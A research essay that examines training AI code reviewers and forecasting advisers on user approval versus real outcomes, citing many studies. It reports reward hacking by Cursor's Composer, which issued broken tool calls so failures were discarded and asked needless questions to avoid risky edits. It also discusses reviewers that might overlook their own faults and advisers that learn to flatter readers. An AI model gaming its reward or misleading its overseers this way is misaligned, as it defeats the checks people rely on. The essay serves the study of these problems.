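Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% when it left its test phase in July 2025 to 78% by April 2026. Zhao measured rival products the same way and found rates of 47% for GitHub Copilot and 45% for OpenAI's Codex. Cynthia and colleagues counted comments that someone had marked as resolved in large Python projects, and found rates of 73% for Copilot and 55% for Codex. The two studies differed in both the projects they covered and how they defined resolution. It is hard to say which difference mattered more, but a resolution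 rate means little unless readers know how it was measured.

Most of Bugbot's improvement came from about 40 major experiments, which *Building a better Bugbot* describes. The team changed the underlying models, the instructions and the surrounding software. For example, it had Bugbot examine the same change several times, with the parts in a different order each time, and kept only the bugs that turned up repeatedly. The team compared versions on the resolution rate and an internal set of test cases.

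Bugbot doesn't seem to have raised its resolution rate by reporting only the bugs that programmers were sure to fix. While the rate rose from 52% to just over 70%, the number of resolved bugs per proposed change more than doubled, so Bugbot must have been reporting roughly 50% more bugs per change than before. This doesn't show that the additional reports were correct.

### Tuning a product and training a model

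Tab's developers train the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Bugbot's developers mostly tuned a product built around existing models. Both methods favour whatever users accept, but tuning optimises for that proxy much less strongly. In forty experiments, a team decides about forty times whether to keep a change, and someone can read each change to check that it makes sense. Training adjusts an enormous number of weights in response to more feedback than anyone could read, and it can produce tricks that no developer would think to write.

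Bugbot's learned rules lie somewhere in between. From each merged change, Bugbot collects downvotes on its comments, programmers' replies, and problems that human reviewers raised but Bugbot missed. It turns these into candidate rules, which are extra instructions for reviewing that team's code, and tests them on later changes. Rules that do well become active, and Bugbot can switch them off if reactions turn negative. By the time of Zhao's post, over 110,000 code repositories had enabled learning and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules.

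Teams can read, edit and delete the rules, which they can't do with a model's weights. The comments from human reviewers are also valuable because they are the only one of the three signals that directly shows what Bugbot missed. The other two depend on what Bugbot reported. A team that regularly downvotes correct but inconvenient warnings could still end up with a rule that suppresses them.

### Were the unresolved reports wrong?

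Research on other AI reviewers suggests that the share of reported bugs that get resolved is not a good measure of correctness. Zhao treats it as one, writing that 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported at launch were resolved, "indicating the rest were false positives".

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied programmers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. The programmers rejected 17,500 of the comments, for the following reasons.

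| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---:|
| The problem wasn't real | 43.3% |
| The programmer had deliberately chosen a less polished solution | 23.7% |
| The programmer preferred to write it differently | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem or was doing so | 4.7% |

Lin and colleagues class the second and third groups, 42% of all rejections, as valid comments that didn't suit the programmer. In one case CodeRabbit recommended handling errors from a remote service, and the programmer replied that the code was only a prototype. Of every 100 Bugbot reports, 48 were unresolved. If those had the same mix as the rejected comments, about 21 of them would have been false positives.

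These figures are only a rough guide to Bugbot. Programmers had replied to 9% of CodeRabbit's comments, and they may be more likely to reply when they disagree. A language model sorted most of the replies into categories, and its choices matched the researchers' well but not perfectly. The categories also depend on what the programmer said, so a comment counts as a false positive if the programmer believed it was one.

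Programmers can be wrong about whether a review comment is correct. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes several times when she thought a comment from OpenAI's reviewer on her own code was mistaken. She found that the reviewer was right only after an hour of close investigation. Most people wouldn't spend an hour on a comment that looked wrong, and their rejection would go into the data as a false alarm.

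Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the advice, often replying "fixed" or "done". Only 67 were about incorrect suggestions, while 112 were about deliberate design decisions. In 25, the programmer planned to deal with the problem later. Bugbot's judge would avoid some of these errors because it reads the final code, but it would still record a postponed fix the same way as a false alarm.

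Programmers at Google also leave useful findings unresolved. The findings in *Please fix this mutant* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2023) were *mutants*, small artificial faults that reveal gaps in a program's tests when the tests fail to notice them. Programmers resolved 38% of all mutants and 60% of the productive ones, meaning those worth acting on. The higher rate for productive mutants shows that resolution is some evidence of value. But a model trained on resolution would learn that reporting the other 40% of productive mutants was a mistake.

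Lin and colleagues nevertheless trained small language models to predict which comments programmers would reject, and proposed using them to hide those comments. Their best model had an F1 score of 76%, which combines the share of predicted rejections that were correct with the share of actual rejections that the model predicted. Hiding comments this way has the same weakness as the hospital filters trained on overridden warnings. If a filter learned to hide every kind of comment in the table, 42 of every 100 comments it hid would be valid. Hiding a comment about error handling may be helpful while the code is a prototype, but the same comment could matter a great deal once customers depend on the code.

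### What a resolution rate favours

Atlassian, which makes software for programming teams, went further than Cursor did with Bugbot and trained a model on resolution for its code reviewer, Rovo Dev. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a general language model writes comments without special training and another checks whether they fit the code. A smaller model then estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to an edit, and Rovo Dev posts only those that score well.

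Atlassian trained this smaller model, which it calls the comment ranker, on more than 53,000 comments, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. The company refers to these labels as "ground truth", a common machine learning term for whatever labels a model learns from, but a changed line doesn't establish that the comment was right.

The ranker also receives only the comment, not the code. It can learn which topics and phrasings tend to come before an edit, but it can't check whether a comment is true, much like the reward model that wasn't given the passage in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. When Atlassian switched to a different language model for writing the comments, the resolution rate stayed about the same, even though the ranker had been trained only on the old model's comments. Atlassian sees this as a sign of robustness, but it is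 also what one would expect if the ranker responds mainly to a comment's subject and style.

The earlier check for whether a comment fits the code takes some account of accuracy. But it relies on another language model's assessment, and the published training method uses no evidence of whether the reported problem was real.

In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,000 Rovo Dev comments by type and compared how often developers resolved each type.

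| Type of comment | What it covers | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Readability | Names, formatting, unused variables | 43.3% |
| Bugs | Logic errors, wrong types, timing problems | 41.9% |
| Maintainability | Documentation, tests, performance, security | 36.2% |
| Design | Structure, complexity, choice of approach | 28.6% |

Comments about formatting are slightly more likely to lead to an edit than reports of bugs. Rewarding a model for resolved comments would therefore give the two about equal weight, though a bug can do far more harm than an untidy line. A filter that used only a comment's type and required a 40% chance of resolution would show comments about readability and bugs but hide all those about design and maintainability, including security.

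The measurement probably explains part of the difference. Goldman and colleagues counted a comment as resolved if a later edit changed the exact line it was attached to. A programmer can fix a variable's name on that line, but a design problem may require changes in several other files, or a separate project next month. Good design advice can therefore be counted as unresolved even when the programmer follows it. The sorting of comments into types was also imprecise, since the language model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

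How a comment is presented also matters. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, programmers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly and 64.6% of those without it. Including such code was the strongest predictor of whether they acted, while clarity and relevance made little difference. Programmers acted most often on the 653 comments with no explanation, at 83.7%, because most were about simple matters such as documentation and naming. Together, these features predicted programmers' responses only slightly better than chance. Even so, rewarding a model when its comments are resolved could still push it toward small problems with ready-made fixes.

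Atlassian has drawn a similar lesson from its data but considers it a good thing, saying that Rovo Dev targets the issues developers most often act on and leaves higher-level improvements to human reviewers. This could work well if the reviewers have enough time and attention. However, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that people wrote 36% fewer comments on changes where Rovo Dev had commented. They interpret this as a lighter workload, but it could also mean that people looked less carefully, and the resolution rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

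### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands rather than reviewing code. Cursor trains it on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

Composer issues commands, known as tool calls, to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training makes a failed attempt less likely next time, but a discarded example has no effect, so over many rounds broken calls can replace ordinary failures. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Cursor's post doesn't explain how the team discovered them.

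The other trick was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A clarifying question is the right response to an unclear request, but Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it.

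This closely resembles omission in an adviser. The questions look responsible, so a user who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect a problem, which became obvious only in figures covering many conversations.

### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report that the developers can use to improve the training.

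Composer's two tricks offer little support for this. Both exploited the way Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward, which didn't require fooling anyone. Cursor discovered the needless questions because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits. Users may well have found the questions annoying, but that evidently didn't lower the reward enough to stop Composer from asking them.

The argument for training on users' reactions is more convincing when users notice failures quickly. Cursor's Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and a programmer whose code crashes will say so or undo the edit. When Cursor compared versions of Composer on real users, training on their reactions made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. A pleasing manner alone is unlikely to produce those improvements if the code doesn't run.

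An edit that stays in the code may still have hidden faults, since a security hole that nobody notices stays in just as a good edit does. The paid programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run their own tests and still approved more faulty programs after the model had trained on an imitation of their judgement. People who use an AI reviewer are in an even weaker position, because they can't complain about a bug that it found but didn't mention. Cursor claims that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but the reward failed to do that in both of Composer's tricks.

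### Bugs inserted on purpose

One way to obtain ground truth for a reviewer is to put the bugs there yourself. OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer based on GPT-4, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The process had five steps:

1. A paid programmer took code written by ChatGPT and added a subtle bug.
2. The programmer described the bug as if they had found it during a review.
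3. They checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one had caught the bug.
5. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

The reward was therefore still a prediction of human opinion, but the raters knew for certain about a bug in the code. McAleese and colleagues explain that raters otherwise struggle to check obscure claims and to notice what a critique leaves out. Raters agreed more often when they could refer to a known bug, and critics trained on unaltered code performed worse.

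CriticGPT caught far more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did.

Inserted bugs are a good test of whether a reviewer misses things, but a poor test of whether it raises false alarms. If a critique mentions the inserted bug and four others, the rater knows that the first is real but has to work out whether the other four are, since the original code may have had faults of its own.

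Deliberately inserted bugs may differ from the bugs that reviewers meet in practice. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. A model could also learn to detect signs of tampering instead of bugs, so the team trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the alterations weren't obvious.

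### Tests and later fixes

Running tests is another way to check a reviewer's claim. If a comment says that a function accepts negative quantities, a test can call the function with one to check. *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, published in March 2026, applies this idea to AI reviewers. According to Alenezi, it derives tests from human reviewers' comments and uses them to assess the AI's reviews. This assessment doesn't depend on whether a programmer liked the AI's comment, but the tests can cover only problems that a human reviewer raised, and models can learn to game tests.

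A test result also applies only to the version of the code that was tested. Alenezi gives an example in which a programmer fixes a fault by moving a check into a separate function, and a later change to that function brings the fault back. The comment is still marked as resolved, and nobody has undone the original fix. In Alenezi's simulated histories, checking each fault only until it first appeared to be fixed detected none of these recurrences, while rechecking whenever relevant code changed detected 80%.

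Developers can also look at what programmers later had to repair. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug detector that Cognition and Applied Compute trained this way. The companies started from changes that fixed bugs and traced each bug back to the change that had introduced it. During training, the detector received the code as it was at that point and had to find the bug. A language model then compared the detector's reports with the known bugs.

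The reward used two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's reports that match a known bug, and recall, $R$, is the share of known bugs that it reports. For each change, the reward was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P + R.$$

If there were no known bugs and the model reported none, both quantities counted as 1. If there was a known bug and the model reported none, or if it reported a bug where there was none, both counted as 0.

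Silence therefore earns a reward only when it is correct. The security flaw from earlier is 90% likely to be real. If the change contains no other bug, reporting the flaw earns $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ on average, and keeping quiet earns $0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$. The programmer's 15% chance of accepting the warning doesn't affect either figure.

It may seem odd that recall has twice the weight of precision, because Feng and colleagues wanted to reduce false alarms. Their overall target was a score called $F_\beta$, which combines average precision and recall:

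$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P + R}.$$

An early version that used the $F_\beta$ score with $\beta = 1$ flagged many harmless changes, so the researchers switched to $\beta = 0.5$ to put more emphasis on precision. They then used a linear approximation of the score around the model's starting performance, because the average of the individual scores isn't the same as the score of the averages. In this approximation, the weights on precision and recall are in the ratio $R^2 : \beta^2P^2$, where $P$ and $R$ are the starting precision and recall. A ratio of one to two implies that the model's recall started at about 35% of its precision. It was missing so many bugs that finding more would raise the score faster than improving precision.

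The resulting model matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger and slower model, on test cases from the same source as its training data. It remained well behind Opus on bugs from Cognition's own code, though training had narrowed the gap in F1 from 0.49 to 0.29. What it learned from later fixes therefore carried over only partly to a different set of bugs.

Labels from later fixes miss bugs that nobody has yet discovered. If the model finds such a bug, there is no later fix to match it, so the report counts as a false alarm. The data are likely to include bugs that crash a program soon after release, but may lack rare security holes. Labels from *reverts*, which undo an earlier change completely, miss even more bugs, because programmers often repair bad code without undoing the change that introduced it.

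Feng and colleagues still used users' reactions to decide how heavily to penalise false alarms and delay. They put more weight on precision after complaints from colleagues who tried the tool. They also measured how long people waited before switching to something else, and used this to set a penalty for slow answers in a final stage of training. Users are a good source of evidence about how many false alarms and how much delay they will tolerate, but the evidence about which reports were correct came from the later fixes.

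### OpenAI's reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a newer AI reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that a comment should be as valuable as possible according to this formula:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

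$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the loss that a correct comment prevents, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the effort a person spends verifying it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the harm done by a wrong one. With some invented numbers, the formula ranks the two comments in the opposite order from Tab's reward. Suppose that fixing the security flaw now saves 300 minutes, checking the warning takes 15, and a false alarm wastes another 30. The warning is then worth $0.9 \times 300 - 15 - 0.1 \times 30 = 252$ minutes. If the remark about the variable's name is certainly correct, saves 2 minutes and takes 3 to read and check, it is worth −1 minute.

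The formula assumes that the programmer acts on a correct comment. If there is only a 15% chance of that, the security warning is still worth about 22 minutes because the possible saving is so large. Trębacz and colleagues present the formula as a goal and don't publish the exact reward they used in training. They say they trained the reviewer to make fewer incorrect and unimportant comments, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that is often wrong.

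Experienced engineers rated the trained reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found it less likely to be wrong or to raise trivial points than a general model that saw only the changed lines. Their ratings are closer to ground truth than the reactions of the people who wrote the changes, but Trębacz says that even experienced engineers find it very hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain.

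Much of the evidence from actual use is about acceptance. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, though OpenAI doesn't say how many comments got reactions. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that programmers at Google gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of a similar tool's comments but resolved about 40%.

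OpenAI also uses acceptance to check whether its reviewer overlooks faults in AI-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it might learn to write code with faults that it then misses. Authors made a change after 46% of comments on AI-written code, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only the problems that the reviewer mentioned, so they don't measure how many it overlooked.

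### Do resolved comments prevent later bugs?

The best evidence that an AI reviewer works would be fewer bugs reaching users. Trębacz and colleagues report that merged changes at OpenAI have needed follow-up bug fixes less often, which is consistent with the reviewer catching real faults. But they give no figures or comparison group, and other things may have changed over the same period, such as the quality of the AI that writes much of the code. Programmers who trust the reviewer might also look less hard for bugs afterwards, which would reduce the number of recorded fixes without improving the software.

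OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, has published more detailed figures for its review bot. In *The Verification Stack* (May 2026), Wang and Smith measure the bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that programmers incorporated. They count precision as perfect on any change where the bot made no suggestions, so a bot that never commented would score 100%. To guard against this, they also report recall, the share of all incorporated suggestions that came from the bot, which would be zero if the bot never commented.

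The study also used automatic analysis tools, whose results don't depend on whether anyone accepted a comment. Over six months, the code became less complex and had fewer potential security vulnerabilities, and the share of it covered by tests rose by nearly 25%. This is some evidence that faster reviewing didn't lower the code's quality. But it comes from one project with no comparison group, and these tools detect warning signs in the code rather than bugs that users encountered.

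Acceptance may become less informative as AI systems handle more of the response to code reviews. Wang and Smith describe a feature in which a coding agent reads the reviewer's comments, changes the code and resubmits it until the reviewer has no more objections. If the agent complies with every comment, the resolution rate will be close to 100%, even if many of the comments are wrong.

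## What does the evidence from intelligence analysis and forecasting show?

People who read intelligence reports can rarely test them the way a programmer tests code. In *AI and expertise*, an article published by the CIA, Martin points out that US policymakers can't sit in on another government's deliberations, which is why they need an intelligence service.

Agencies also learn late, if ever, whether they were right. A judgement that a foreign leader wants a nuclear weapon may stay unresolved for decades. Readers' opinions of a report are available the same day, and they matter because senior readers control budgets and appointments and influence what the agencies investigate next. An agency that needed a quick way to measure an AI adviser would be tempted to ask readers whether they found its reports useful. It would then resemble Prendergast's firm, which can compare a worker's report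 only with the supervisor's opinion.

### The Iraq weapons reports

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies wrongly reported that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. *Individuals vs. BARD* notes that a Senate committee and the Silberman–Robb commission both condemned the analysis as inadequate.

The commission, which reported to the president in 2005, found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' conclusions, but it criticised the daily briefs that went to the president and other senior officials. Their striking headlines and constant repetition gave the impression that there were many independent sources when there were few, and the agencies sometimes failed to pass on later information that cast doubt on what they had reported. The commission thought the briefs seemed to be selling intelligence to keep their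 most important reader interested, and apparently nobody had ordered the agencies to do this or to leave out the later information.

Paul Pillar, then a senior US intelligence officer for the Middle East, describes a different kind of influence. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) quotes him comparing possible threats to a field of rocks, too many for the agencies to look under. If policymakers keep asking about the same few rocks, the agencies concentrate on those, and the volume of reports makes the threat there look bigger than it is. Pillar regards this as politicisation. His account is compatible with the commission's finding, because repeated questions can change which evidence the agencies gather without anyone telling them what to conclude.

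### Rules for human analysts

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the rules for US analysts. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Several of the rules address the distortions that an acceptance reward might cause:

- Analysts must not shape their assessments to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy.
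- They must acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgements.
- They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.
- They must express likelihood with a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80%.

The fixed terms are useful because people interpret such words very differently. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes a declassified CIA study that found surprising variation even among a small group of pilots. The ranges are still too wide to train on. If an analyst calls an event likely and it happens, the Brier penalty could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20, depending on which probability the analyst had in mind.

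The directive requires each agency to evaluate its reports against these standards, but it doesn't require anyone to score forecasts against events. These evaluations are expert ratings, and they aren't very reliable. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues in which individual raters applied the standards inconsistently, and only groups of three or more produced dependable ratings. Even reliable ratings might not reward accuracy. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the agencies took their ideas of good practice from respected insiders without systematically testing them, and that some of these practices may make analysis worse.

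### Has anyone trained an intelligence tool on approval?

There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that an intelligence agency has deployed a tool trained on its users' approval, and secrecy is no reason to assume that one has. The agencies are in a hurry to adopt AI. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director as saying that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach. But this doesn't show what rewards developers use to train the agencies' tools.

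The published research is mostly on recommender systems, which choose what each analyst should read. *Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with a small example. Five analysts rate documents from 1 to 5, and the system can also infer ratings from clicks. To choose between two documents that Analyst 1 hasn't read, the system uses only the ratings of colleagues whose past ratings resembled hers, and it recommends the fifth document over the sixth. Analyst 3 gave the sixth document a 5, but this doesn't affect the recommendation because Analyst 3's past ratings were unrelated to Analyst 1's.

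That would be a sensible way to recommend films, but in an intelligence agency the colleague with different tastes may be investigating a rival explanation. Gadepally and colleagues acknowledge that defence and intelligence lack ground truth. They write that a shop can count sales, whereas an agency wants to know whether an action made a mission more likely to succeed, which is speculative.

Stray argues that a recommender that learns from clicks could bias a whole community of analysts. If analysts tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, and clicks move a report up everyone else's list, they may all end up reading the same reports. Analysts also help decide what information the agencies collect, so a recommender could affect what is collected as well as what is read.

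Stray's article warns about systems that researchers were only beginning to design. One was a daily summary tailored to each analyst, similar to the president's brief. *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with analysts about how they share information, which were meant to help later teams build the summary.

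As a remedy, Stray suggests having people rate a sample of the system's output on a scale based on Directive 203, then training a model to predict those ratings. The reward would then no longer come from the reader, whom the system has the most incentive to flatter. Stray accepts that this could at best make a system as unbiased as a careful human analyst. The raters would also judge a report's quality before anyone knew whether its forecasts were right. Readers' reactions would still be useful, since readers know best which questions matter to them and how soon they need an answer.

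### Scoring people against events

Readers' respect for an expert can be a poor guide to that expert's accuracy. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from prominent political and economic experts and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

Intelligence analysts seem to do better than that. Mandel and Barnes studied a Canadian unit and found that its analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and were well calibrated overall. Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, such as saying 75% when their record justified 90%, and they were more underconfident when the forecast mattered more for policy. One would not expect this from people trying to impress a minister with bold predictions, although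 caution can also be a way of avoiding blame.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* attributes the analysts' accuracy to accountability, which is a reasonable objection to the idea that powerful readers always make advice worse. A reader who demands reasons and remembers mistakes may well improve it, but that reader is using ground truth, at least informally. The Canadian results also come from a single unit and cover only forecasts whose outcomes eventually became known.

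The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has tested outcome scoring on a larger scale. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* reports that by 2010 the agency had set up classified prediction markets, where employees with access to secret information could bet on future events. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a public tournament in which five university teams forecast hundreds of events, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a certain date. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of one team helped write, says that the teams could use any method they liked and that the team with the best Brier score won.

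The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world who had no access to secret information. It gave them brief training in probability, had them work in groups, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. The best forecasters became known as superforecasters, and the project could identify them by their scores rather than by how convincing they sounded. Harford adds that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, which suggests that rewarding accuracy can weaken the habit of defending one's own side.

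### Training a model on resolved questions

Developers can use the same scores to train a language model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used a model with 14 billion parameters and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Training went as follows:

1. The researchers picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close.
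2. They retrieved news headlines from before that date and gave them to the model with the question.
3. The model reasoned about the question several times and stated a probability each time.
4. A program compared each probability with what had happened and calculated the Brier penalty.
5. Training made the answers with smaller penalties more likely, and the model moved on to the next question in chronological order.

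Honest forecasts get the best Brier scores on average, but GRPO, a common training method, can undo this incentive by rescaling the rewards. It takes the reward for each answer, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by how much the rewards vary. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the penalty for the 100% answer is smaller by 0.01. If it doesn't, the penalty is larger by 0.19, so the 90% answer does better on average. But dividing by the variation makes the two differences equal in size. The 100% answer then gains nine times out of ten and loses the same amount one time in ten, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

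That seems to be what happened. With GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers left out the division, only 7.9% were that extreme.

The model can also cheat without meaning to, by learning the answer from information that came out after the date of the forecast. The researchers took several precautions against such leaks:

- **One pass.** The model saw each training question only once. When it went over old questions again, it memorised how they had turned out.
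- **Later test questions.** Every forecast in the test was dated after the last training question had been settled.
- **A check on the headlines.** Search engines sometimes misdate articles, so another model looked for news that nobody could have known at the time, and the researchers dropped those test questions.
- **Scheduled closing dates.** Suppose someone collects settled questions in June and finds one that asks whether a minister will resign by December. It can only have been settled early because the minister resigned, so its presence gives away the answer. The researchers kept only test questions that were due to close before they collected the data.

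They then compared the results on 1,265 test questions. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and lower is better for both measures.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

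The trained model beat o1, a much larger model that was among the best at the time, but was still well behind the market. For this result, its training also included about 100,000 automatically generated questions, and some of the improvement came from combining seven answers.

The Brier score measures only the accuracy of the predicted probability, so the researchers added deductions for gibberish and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for a good explanation. An intelligence report is mostly explanation, and an adviser trained this way could give misleading reasons for accurate probabilities.

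*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of the problem of leaks by training on events that haven't happened yet, so no article can reveal their outcomes. Its software generates about 2,000 questions a day and stores the model's forecasts and reasoning. When an event is settled, the software retrieves the stored forecast, calculates the reward and updates the model. Because training has to wait for outcomes, the method favours questions that are settled within days or weeks. The researchers report that the models' forecasts improved over time.

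### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters have recently caught up with very good human ones. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

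AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI system had won.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

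None of this proves that training on outcomes made the difference. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading systems usually come from specialised companies that build extra software around a model, and that general models are only about six months behind. The companies don't all say how they train. But public rankings based on outcomes let developers see which of their ideas work, and this is itself a way of selecting for accuracy.

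Some of the systems' accuracy may also come from other forecasters. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants can see the market's price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than copying that price would have, and that none demonstrably did better. An adviser working on a secret question would have no public price to copy, though an agency could provide a price by running a classified market, as IARPA did.

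### From tournaments to intelligence questions

Tournament questions have a deadline and a clear answer, while many intelligence questions are about intentions. Suppose two advisers both give a 40% chance that a country will attack its neighbour within six months. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the government wants to attack and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will manage to in time. The other thinks there is only a 40% chance that it wants to attack, but that if it does, it will certainly attack within six months. They get the same Brier score whatever happens, although they disagree about the government's intentions, which are what the minister most needs to know. Their forecasts could differ on other questions, such as whether the attack will come within two years or whether the army will stockpile fuel. An agency can learn a good deal about intentions from such questions, but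 only if someone thinks to ask the right ones.

Policymakers also want to know what would happen if they acted, for example whether sanctions would stop a weapons programme. If they never impose the sanctions, the forecast can't be scored. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

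Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell a policymaker what effect a decision would have. Governments tend to impose sanctions when a programme is already advancing quickly, so an adviser could accurately predict that sanctioned programmes usually continue, even if sanctions slow them down. To study this, the institute is using a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in a real crisis.

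A good forecast can score badly because people acted on it. If an adviser gives an 80% chance of an attack and the government responds by sending troops who prevent it, the Brier penalty is 0.64. A forecast of 10% would have received a penalty of only 0.01. Training on many such cases would teach an adviser to play down the threats that a warning could help prevent.

Scoring forecasts also doesn't correct the bias Pillar describes, which arises when policymakers steer which questions analysts investigate. If a minister asks twenty questions about one country's weapons and none about its neighbour's, an adviser can answer all twenty accurately and still leave the minister with the wrong idea of where the danger lies. *FutureWorld* generates its questions automatically from a wide range of sources, and an agency could do something similar so that the people who read the answers don't choose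 all the questions.

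## How does a counterfactual oracle remove the reward for influencing people?

An adviser scored on what happens, instead of on whether people accept its advice, can still learn to influence them. If people act on a forecast, the adviser can improve its score by changing what they do. This is hard to avoid in medicine because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, people often predict a disease in order to prevent it.

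Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of a serious complication without treatment and a 5% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose forecast risk is 20% or more.

| Forecast | Doctors' decision | Actual risk | Expected Brier penalty |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | Don't treat | 40% | 0.36 |
| 19% | Don't treat | 40% | 0.28 |
| 20% | Treat | 5% | 0.07 |
| 40% | Treat | 5% | 0.17 |

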